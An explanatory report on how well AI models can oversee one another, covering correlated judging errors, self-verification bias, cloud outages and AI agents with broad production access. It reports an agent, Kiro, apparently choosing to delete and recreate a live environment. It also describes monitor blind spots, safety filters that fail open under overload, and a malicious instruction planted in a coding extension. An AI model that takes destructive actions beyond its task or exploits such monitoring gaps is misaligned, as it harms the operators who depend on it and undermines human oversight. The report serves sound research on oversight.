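In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared mistakes in the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and in those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a test collection run at Stanford. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description.

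Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong option. On Helm this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which offer ten options, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent expected by chance.

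On Helm, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Accuracy mattered far more there. In the researchers' regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. Shared origins mattered more on the Hugging Face data, which cover mostly open-weight models, than on Helm. A shared company added nearly 7 points and a shared base architecture nearly 8.

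Models from different companies can still give the same wrong answers. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

Another experiment used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. The grading model overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked their errors as correct whenever it made the same ones. It overrated models from its own company or family more than others. A company that uses its largest model to grade its smaller ones is therefore likely to get scores that are too high.

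In a simulated job market, the researchers let each employer interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable. Exclusion was much higher when every employer used the same model, but only slightly higher when they used different models from a single company. This is fairly good news for an integrated company, which can train several different models without buying one from a competitor.

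### Models as judges

Multiple-choice tests measure knowledge, whereas a monitor has to judge somebody else's work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether models that judge written answers favour models similar to themselves. They first defined a measure of similarity, called CAPA, from multiple-choice answers:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

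Observed agreement uses the probabilities the two models assign to each option, so it distinguishes a near-tie from a confident answer. Expected agreement is how much two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would.

Nine AI judges then marked the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and its mark averaged 0.84. Part of this arose because better models are both more similar to a good judge and more often right, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from a more accurate Llama model.

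Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same band from other developers. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. They warned that developers may come to depend on AI checkers just as the checkers' errors become more alike. The evidence is a correlation across existing models on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't establish why more accurate models make more similar mistakes or whether the trend will continue.

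Newer work has mostly found the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. To express what such a panel is worth, he used a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)·r)

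Here n is the number of judges and r is their average error correlation. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. He estimated that a panel of ten people would have been worth four to six votes. Many of the items are ambiguous, and a model that disagrees with most people may not be mistaken. But even on the clearest items, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

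Kohli's models included GPT-4o, which was already old by 2026. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Each model chose the better response 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three competing companies' models supplied about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

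### One company or several

Kohli and Hossain and colleagues compared judges from the same source with judges from different sources. The last column below applies the formula for two checks to the correlations they reported, assuming for illustration that each check misses 5 per cent of cases.

| Pair of checks | Error correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.25% |
| Different families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.1% |
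| Same family (Kohli) | 0.44 | 2.3% |
| Different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42 | 2.2% |
| Two Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.2% |
| The same check twice | 1 | 5% |

If these correlations carry over to monitoring, replacing a sibling model with a competitor's would barely change the result, so separate ownership alone would not make the checks independent. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated. However, he had few same-family pairs to compare, and the Gemini models in the other study were all from various generations of one developer's products, so neither comparison is precise.

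AI models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. The choice of questions matters because a very surprising event makes all forecasters wrong together, which raises the correlation between their errors.

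Voting among models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 91 per cent. Yet at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98 per cent of the questions. An answer may therefore be worth considering even when only one model gives it. But if any one model's objection could stop an agent, the agent would rarely get anything done.

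### Hard cases or shared blind spots

Two models may miss the same cases because their developers trained them on similar text, or because some cases are hard for everyone. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that measurements of shared error depend heavily on how the researcher treats difficulty. Their criticism deserves some weight because Garg also co-wrote the 2025 study of correlated errors, and Raghavan helped introduce the idea of algorithmic monoculture.

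A reanalysis of the Helm and Hugging Face data used a method from educational testing. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then predicts how often each model should be right. Only agreement beyond that prediction counts as excess correlation. On Helm, the excess correlation shrank sharply once question difficulty was included, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

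But the method has to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared nearly independent, because the method treated any question they all missed as hard. When they added other companies' models, the OpenAI models appeared correlated again. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any amount of agreement. They could not determine whether the Helm models share blind spots. On the Hugging Face data, they concluded that some monoculture exists, because the models formed clusters that matched their developers and families better than their skills.

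This dispute matters less than it first seems to someone who relies on two checks, because an attack that both miss gets through whatever the cause. Suppose that any model would catch the same nine out of ten attacks, and that each model has a separate 50 per cent chance of catching the tenth. Two models with no common training would each miss 5 per cent of attacks, and both would miss 2.5 per cent. That is almost the same as in the example with a correlation of 0.5, although here difficulty alone causes the joint misses.

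The right remedy depends on why models make the same mistake. If they share a blind spot, a differently trained model may help. If the case is hard for every model, the company needs better evidence, a human investigator or a barrier that does not depend on anyone recognising the attack. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judging system from other vendors. The study could not separate the effect of shared training from those of overly literal reading, unstated marking conventions and disagreement among the human raters.

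Faulty answer keys can also create apparent correlation, especially among very accurate models. If the key were wrong on 4 per cent of items, and two judges each made unrelated errors on 4 per cent, their measured correlation would be about 0.46, which is in the range that Hossain and colleagues found for leading models. They found that wrong labels had little effect, but they report that test for their ten open-weight judges, which were wrong more than a third of the time, making their measured correlation much less sensitive to faulty labels. Adjusting for difficulty also hardly changed the correlation between leading models on the main test, but they measured difficulty by the errors of weaker models, which may not show what is hard for a strong one.

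Mistakes in answer keys do not fully explain why models share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied estimation questions, such as how many of something exist in a country. Two models' average errors on the same items correlated at about 0.65 by the more robust measures. An audit found that 5.5 per cent of the answer key's answers were possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the shared error only slightly.

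### A model checking its own work

The models in the judging studies mostly assessed text that others had written. An integrated company also has its model check that model's output, which adds the risk that the model will accept its own flawed reasoning.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models and nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, school mathematics and factual questions. One model solved a problem and another accepted or rejected the solution. The researchers measured the checker's value as the share of accepted solutions that were correct, minus the solver's accuracy. If a solver is right 60 per cent of the time and 75 per cent of the accepted solutions are right, the checker adds 15 percentage points.

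Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family, less when it came from the same family, and least when a model checked its own work. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their relatives, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. A checker accepted more wrong solutions the more closely the other model's solutions resembled its own.

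Self-checking produced poor results partly because newer reasoning models often review their work while solving a problem, which left less for a second review by the same model to find. Qwen3 reviewed its work in 96 per cent of its answers and DeepSeek's models in 73 per cent, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for two older model families.

Lu and colleagues treat some models from the same company as different families, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and the versions of a model before and after its final training. A company that keeps several distinct models of its own may therefore get some of the benefit of checking across families. All the models tested were open-weight and had at most 72 billion parameters. Mathematical answers were much easier to check than factual ones, and monitoring an agent in a company's network may resemble either task, depending on whether the evidence can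 be tested.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar bias when models checked answers to questions about medical images. The researchers hid which model had written each answer and looked only at wrong answers. They also adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how readily checkers generally accepted each model's errors. Every checker was still more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models.

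These findings are consistent with the similar correlations within and across companies. A competitor's model may share most of the first model's general blind spots but still be less likely to accept its particular mistakes. A competitor's model is more useful for checking the first model's work than as another judge on a panel.

### Is the company's own model the best-informed checker?

A developer can reply that its own model's advantages outweigh this bias. The model may be the most capable one available, and the developer can give it the agent's private reasoning, the internal documentation and the logs of the systems involved, while an outsider would get only some of this material.

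*VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a model can usefully check its own work. The model can compare several attempts and investigate where they differ, focus on one claim and look up or recalculate the evidence for it, and follow checks that people wrote after earlier failures. These advantages come from information and procedure, so a different model with the same records and instructions could have them too.

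A model from another company may lack the ability to check a stronger model's work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models look for errors in advanced mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of three leading companies' models in the comparison, could not identify errors in the stronger models' work. GPT-5 was also better at criticising its own answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro was. But both Gemini and GPT-5, a strong model from another company, had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's answers.

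A weaker checker can still be valuable if its errors are unrelated to those of the model it checks. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models were wrong on about 11 per cent of pairs and small open-weight models on 34 per cent, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the two groups' errors. Allowing for the unequal error rates, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8 per cent of pairs, compared with about 5.3 per cent for two leading models from different companies. The small model would therefore miss slightly fewer of the leading model's errors, but using it would take more work. It would disagree with the leading model on about 35 per cent of pairs, compared with 11 per cent for a second leading model, and somebody would have to settle those disagreements.

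*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found a similar trade-off. A strong reviewer based on a different model found 58 per cent of factual errors and 53 per cent of inconsistencies, against 48 and 37 per cent for the main comparison method. On code, it also found slightly more errors, but only 36 per cent of its objections were correct, against 47 per cent for the comparison method, and its overall score was lower.

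The evidence therefore supports using a capable model as the checker and giving it everything the company knows, but gives less support to using the same model as the one being checked. A developer may understandably refuse to send its code and its model's reasoning to a competitor, but it could run another organisation's open-weight model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did when it analysed the July attack. This would diversify the models without adding an outside party, since the company would still choose the checker, write its instructions and decide what to do about its objections.

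### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went further, and each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. This brought in different people and tests as well as different models.

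*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's part of the exercise, which tested for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, whistleblowing, help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests and oversight. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat, however, grouped o4-mini with the models that resisted jailbreaks. The reports may differ because resisting a jailbreak and refusing a plainly harmful request are different tests.

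An outside developer had found worrying behaviour in models that millions of people were already using through ChatGPT. OpenAI had not necessarily missed it, and may have known about the behaviour and relied on other safeguards. Anthropic also ran its tests in simulated settings with some of the safeguards outside the models disabled. To measure how often the two companies miss the same failures, both would have to test the same model separately and compare what they found.

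The companies studied what the models tended to do, not complete scenarios of how they could cause serious harm. Anthropic's researchers cautioned that the science of such tests was still far from mature. The results also dated quickly, since OpenAI (2025) had launched GPT-5 by the time it published its report. Each company tested only models that the other had already released, so the tests could not have delayed a launch.

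## Cloud faults at Google and Anthropic in 2025: one shared system against three separate ones

Two AI models that never made the same mistake could still fail together if they ran on the same cloud. Outsiders can study such failures fairly well because cloud companies often publish detailed reports on their larger outages. In June 2025, one faulty database entry reached every region of Google's cloud within seconds. Two months later, Anthropic, which runs Claude on three kinds of chip, had three smaller faults at once and took weeks to diagnose them.

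### How blank fields stopped Google Cloud

Google divides its cloud into regions, groups of data centres in one part of the world, so that a fault in one region can be contained there. But every region runs the same control plane, the software that accepts or rejects requests and changes to the cloud. One part of it, Service Control, checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's usage quota.

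*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report. On 29 May Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The new code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release. Google therefore installed the code everywhere without running the faulty part, which crashed on an empty entry. Google had also left out a feature flag, which would have let engineers turn on the code for a few projects at a time, starting with the company's own. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault before it affected customers.

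At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google copied the change to all regions within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. They had the new check's off switch ready after about 25 minutes and had applied it everywhere after 40. Smaller regions started to recover first. In the large Iowa region, the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the database at once and overloaded it, because Google had not programmed them to wait for random intervals before trying again. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

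Customers waited longer than those 40 minutes. According to Google's preliminary account, copied in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), the regions outside Iowa took about two hours to recover. Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began, because its status page depended on the infrastructure that had failed. Some customers also ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud, so they got no alarm.

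The outage hit Google Workspace, Google's security products and dozens of cloud services, including several for AI. BTW Media's *One policy every region* notes that resources already running were mostly unaffected, but requests for a new decision or change failed. The service that manages permissions was also returning errors, so someone supervising an AI agent might have been unable to revoke its access while the machine it ran on kept working.

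### What ownership had to do with it

Shared software and common ownership both contributed to the outage, but at different points:

| What happened | Role of shared software | Role of common ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Service Control crashed in every region | Every region ran the same code and received the same data | None; separate owners with the same code and data would have crashed too |
| Workspace and Google's security products failed | Their requests pass through the same control plane | Google runs its own products on its own systems |
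| Replit and parts of Cloudflare failed | Both relied on Google's cloud | None; they were customers |
| Google's status page failed | It depended on the infrastructure it was meant to report on | Google hosted its own notices |
| The fix reached every region in 40 minutes | One switch worked everywhere | One company could apply it without asking anyone |

Owning the control plane was enough for Google to repair the fault quickly. Owning the chips, models and applications as well doesn't seem to have helped, and it meant more of Google's products could fail at once.

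The outage affected companies that Google does not own. Dataconomy's *Why your apps all broke at once today* (2025) lists Spotify, Discord, Snapchat, the chatbot service Character.AI, and the AI coding tools Cursor and Replit among them. GitLab's *Incident Review* records that GitLab, which hosts code repositories, completely lost its web-page hosting because that service kept its files in Google's storage.

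### Cloudflare's missing backup

Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, was down for nearly two and a half hours. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) explains that many of the company's products keep settings and login data in a shared store called Workers KV, whose central copy depended on an outside cloud provider. About 90 per cent of requests to the store failed, as did every request to Workers AI, which Cloudflare's customers use to run AI models.

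Some of Cloudflare's monitoring and emergency controls also failed because they needed Workers KV. Administrators' sessions could not save their command logs, so anything an attacker did in one of them would have gone unrecorded. An emergency override for disconnecting Cloudflare's device-security software stopped working.

According to Robinson and Trautmann, in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance*, Cloudflare's Workers KV store originally wrote everything to two outside providers and could run on either. But the providers had different limits and ways of failing, and keeping their data consistent was hard. Earlier in 2025, Cloudflare dropped one of them, knowing the risk and intending the arrangement to be temporary. When the other failed in June, Cloudflare could not simply switch back, because it had dismantled the old connection and the code was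 out of date.

Cloudflare then built a second store on its own machines and kept the outside provider. Its engineers first copied new data to both, then slowly moved Cloudflare's internal services over and compared the answers. They found a case in which users might not see a change they had just made, so the engineers briefly reversed the move and fixed the problem. Cloudflare ultimately wants to drop the outside provider. That would protect it from another fault at Google, but both copies would then depend on Cloudflare's own engineering.

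Cloudflare soon caused a serious outage itself. Cloudflare (2025) reported that on 18 November 2025 a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file it uses to recognise bots. Cloudflare sent the file to every machine in its network, where it exceeded a size limit and crashed the software. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reports about five and a half hours of downtime. A company that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both that day. As at Google in June, the trigger was data sent everywhere at once, and engineers tend to release data less carefully than code.

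Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 also exposed hidden dependencies between separately owned services. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* traces it to the automation that updates the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. Amazon ran three independent copies of the updating program for safety. One copy, running late, applied an old list of addresses just as another was deleting old lists, which left DynamoDB with no address. Other Amazon services that relied on the database then failed too. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region, because Redshift looked up their user accounts in Virginia. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) measured a disruption of more than 15 hours that affected Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat, and heise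 online's *AWS Outage* adds the messenger Signal. An office that kept Signal as a backup for Slack would have had little reason to suspect that both depended on the same Amazon region.

### Three bugs in Claude

In August 2025 Anthropic ran Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sold access directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three unrelated bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September.

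The earliest fault was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some ordinary requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests. The share peaked at 0.18 per cent on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Vertex AI.

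Misrouting a small share of requests can affect many users, because an agent sends many requests during a task. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 45 has about a 30 per cent chance of being affected at least once. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one misrouted message. However, a conversation that reached the wrong server usually stayed there, so the errors were not random and some users were affected much more than others.

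On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured the TPU servers behind its own service. Claude then occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or made obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

The remaining bug also affected TPUs and was the hardest to find. To write each word or part of a word, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate, and the software picks at random from the most likely ones. The probabilities are spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a shortcut to find the most likely candidates quickly. Different steps of the calculation also used different numerical precision, so they could rank different candidates first, and the software sometimes dropped the most likely one. Anthropic had patched one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it corrected the mismatch in precision and removed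 the patch. The patch had been hiding a separate fault in the shortcut, which returned completely wrong candidates under certain conditions. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected two other models.

The last two bugs were specific to TPUs, so they could not degrade answers produced on the other chips. Neither affected customers on Bedrock or Vertex AI. Anthropic does not say which chips served Vertex AI, so customers there may have been protected by a separate deployment rather than by different hardware. The routing error did not depend on the type of chip and appeared on all three platforms, though at very different rates.

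### Ten minutes at Google, weeks at Anthropic

Google found its fault in ten minutes. Anthropic's routing error began on 5 August, but the company did not start investigating until late that month and deployed a fix on 4 September. The fix reached Bedrock, the last platform, on 18 September.

Most of the difference comes from how the systems failed. Google's customers got error messages, while Claude's users still got answers, most of them usable. Anthropic had tested its changes, including with safety evaluations, and tried them on small groups first, but the tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. I find this the most worrying part, because an AI model that monitors other AI systems could deteriorate in the same way. It would keep approving and rejecting actions, but less accurately and without any error message.

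The variety of platforms made the bugs harder to find. Each one produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints contradicted one another and looked like random variation. When complaints surged on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change.

Hardware can't be the whole explanation, because something similar happened in 2026 without a hardware fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes another run of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, and says that the systems running the model were unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) explains that each change affected different users at different times. One change, which Willison (2026) quotes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality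 reports*, was meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour away, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. Although Anthropic made both the model and the application, it took until 20 April to fix all three problems.

Privacy rules also slowed the 2025 investigation. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers may read conversations, particularly those users haven't submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore couldn't freely examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs, and relied heavily on users to send examples. Anthropic has promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening user privacy. A company that owned all four layers and had the same rules would have faced the same obstacle.

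Outsiders had even less information. In early September, Anthropic reported on its status page that the longest-running bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). Eight days later, the company reported in its post-mortem that the bug had affected 16 per cent of requests in the worst hour and 30 per cent of Claude Code users. The descriptions may be compatible, since the share of affected requests was small for most of the month, but customers could not have worked out the larger figures themselves.

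### Releasing changes in stages

A company can prevent many shared failures without giving up ownership of anything. The simplest method is to release a change to a small part of the system, wait, and continue only if nothing breaks. Google did this with its code in May 2025 but not with the policy data in June. Its engineers were working on the problem within two minutes of the first crashes, so a short pause after the first region might have confined the damage there. The drawback is that different regions would have applied different quotas for a few minutes. Google has since promised to copy such data in steps, with enough time to detect problems.

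Anthropic's experience shows that stages are of little use if the tests at each stage can't detect the fault. The company has developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. That should help with errors like the misrouting, which arose from how live traffic moved between servers.

### Regions and spare parts in London

Separating regions can also work, as a power failure in London showed on 20 October 2026. Google Cloud (2026) reports that an underground cable failed outside a data centre, cutting one of its two main power feeds while Google had the other disconnected for repairs. Two controllers should have started the emergency generators, but both ran identical logic and read the same sensors, which detected voltage on the disconnected feed. Neither started the generators, and the batteries ran out within minutes. For this fault,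 two controllers gave no more protection than one, which is the extreme case of the formula for two correlated checks.

The region has three zones, and services are supposed to survive the loss of any one. Some did, including Bigtable, a database, which switched to copies in other zones for customers who had paid for them. Others struggled because redirected work overloaded the surviving zones. Apigee X, which manages traffic between programs, should have kept its three copies of certain data in three separate zones, but a scheduling error had put two of them in the zone that lost power.

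The main disruption lasted just over six hours. Google found no effects outside the London region, whereas the June 2025 fault had reached every region. Google owned everything both times, so the difference in spread came from the separation between regions.

The London outage also supports testing backups under realistic conditions. Google had tested the generators under load six days earlier and found the problems that led to the repairs, but no test had revealed that the controllers would misread a disconnected feed. Google has since corrected the controllers, repeated the tests and had site staff practise the emergency procedure twice every shift.

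### One safety filter for every Gemini model

An outage at Google on 27 February 2026 bears more directly on AI safety. Google changed the configuration of a filtering service that checks requests for all its Gemini models. According to Google Cloud, certain requests then caused the filter to lose capacity, and customers of every Gemini model on Vertex AI got overload errors. An automatic alert reached engineers after 17 minutes. They reversed the change and added capacity, and service returned to normal after 1 hour and 58 minutes. An older Gemini model kept as a backup would have failed too, and the outage also affected Google's own AI customer-support agent.

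A company that sends all requests through one filter is less likely to repeat Anthropic's mistake of leaving its biological-weapons classifiers out of one channel for eleven months. But a fault in that filter can cause every model behind it to fail.

The owner also has to decide in advance whether a broken check should let requests through (fail open) or refuse them (fail closed). The Gemini filter seems to have failed closed, since customers got errors. After the June 2025 outage, Google promised to make Service Control fail open. That is sensible for quotas, because at worst some customers briefly exceed their allowance. But if a safety filter failed open, an attacker could try to overload it and then send any request unchecked.

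Cloudflare had to make the same choice in June 2025. Its login service failed closed and locked out legitimate users. Engineers switched off some of the checks in its test for telling people from bots. This let visitors through, but someone could have reused the same proof of being human.

Google could reduce this conflict by running several copies of the Gemini filter and updating them at different times, so that a bad configuration would disable only one. The remedies it announced were mandatory validation during rollouts and closer monitoring of critical dependencies.

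## AI agents with rights over their maker's own systems: Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud failed while an AI agent, Kiro, was working on it. Amazon had built both Kiro and the service it was changing. Anthropic and OpenAI also run agents on their own systems, including some that use models they don't sell. Engineers and ordinary automation caused the 2025 cloud faults at Google, Cloudflare and Anthropic.

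### The Cost Explorer interruption

The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, Amazon's engineers let Kiro make changes to a system in mid-December, and the agent concluded that it should "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the running software and settings that make up the service. The interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported a second outage. A senior employee called both outages "small but entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let an agent resolve problems without intervening.

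Amazon replied the next day that a user's error in configuring access, not AI, had caused the interruption. It said the fault affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. Computing, storage and databases kept running, and no customer contacted Amazon about the interruption. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds that the region was one of Amazon's two in mainland China. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

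The Decoder links the second outage to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding tools. Amazon called the claim that this outage had affected its cloud business "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute was partly about which division was affected.

After the December interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

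### What both accounts accept

A role in a cloud system is a named set of permissions that a person or program uses. In a statement quoted by The Stack, Amazon said the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". The Decoder, summarizing the press account, reported that the AI tools had the same permissions as their operators. Amazon and the press therefore agree that someone working with Kiro had enough authority to interrupt a live service. Amazon required a second person's review only afterwards.

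Amazon told CRN that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action, and that users choose which actions it may take. If Kiro did delete the environment, an engineer had either approved the command or changed the default. Either would fit both Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's.

Amazon also argued that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same interruption. The role did allow that much damage whoever used it, but the argument is less convincing about how likely the damage was, because an experienced engineer would rarely start a repair by deleting a live service.

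Amazon had an interest in blaming the settings because, as GeekWire notes, it sells the same kind of agent to customers. It had no supplier to accuse, but it could still blame an employee's mistake instead of its product. No outside firm published logs that could be used to check Amazon's account, and the public learned of the incident two months later from anonymous employees.

### Limiting what one command can destroy

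Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions that the current task requires. If Kiro's task was to correct a setting, it needed a role that could edit that setting but not delete anything. The cloud would then have refused the deletion, and Kiro could have damaged only that setting rather than the whole of Cost Explorer in that region. The role it actually had may have allowed even more damage, because Amazon's statements give the extent of the interruption but not everything the role could have deleted.

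Least privilege is difficult to apply to repairs because nobody knows in advance exactly which permissions a repair will need. Engineers in a hurry may grant broad permissions and forget to remove them. A partial remedy is to make the extra permissions expire automatically after an hour.

With separate credentials, an agent signs in under its own identity instead of an engineer's. This lets the company give the agent fewer permissions than the engineer, though separate credentials alone don't limit the damage it can do. An engineer could keep the right to delete an environment in an emergency while Kiro lacked it. The company could also cut off the agent without locking out the person who had to repair the damage, and the logs would show which of them had issued a command. If both use one role, a deletion is logged under the engineer's name even when the agent chose it, which makes "user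 error" hard to dispute.

Two-person approval holds a dangerous command until a second person, signed in separately, accepts it. An approved deletion would do as much damage as before, but no engineer or agent could cause it alone. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that such access should require peer review whether or not AI is involved.

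This works only if the second person examines the command. SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, surveyed 1,100 developers and found that 96 per cent did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before adding it to a project. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, expects the volume of AI-written code to push human testers to use AI themselves. A model that checks another model's work often misses the same errors.

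Excessive permissions also help attackers. In 2025, someone added malicious instructions for the model to an Amazon Q extension for a code editor. Amazon traced the problem to an access token with broader permissions than it should have had.

Amazon's shop had larger failures in March 2026. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, says a fault on 2 March caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and another on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders. Before the second fault, someone had released a change without formal documentation and approval. Amazon reportedly responded with a 90-day programme that requires two people to review an engineer's work before any code change to about 335 critical systems.

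Amazon disputed much of the coverage. It said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that AI-written code had caused none of them. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI. That denial is compatible with a rule covering every change to certain systems, whether or not the engineer used AI. Amazon conceded that its systems had let a user's error have "broader impact than it should have". In the 5 March failure, the missing approval seems to have mattered more than who or what wrote the code.

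### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its own work AI does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

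The word "led" comes from a six-level scale by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. At the level called "collaborates", an AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At the next level, "leads", it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at one of these two levels. None was at the highest level, where an AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement.

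Anthropic produced the ratings using its own models and internal work records, including Slack messages. The models may misjudge Claude's part in a project, and the records may omit much of the thinking that people did, so the percentage could be too high or too low. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the exact percentage, if Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

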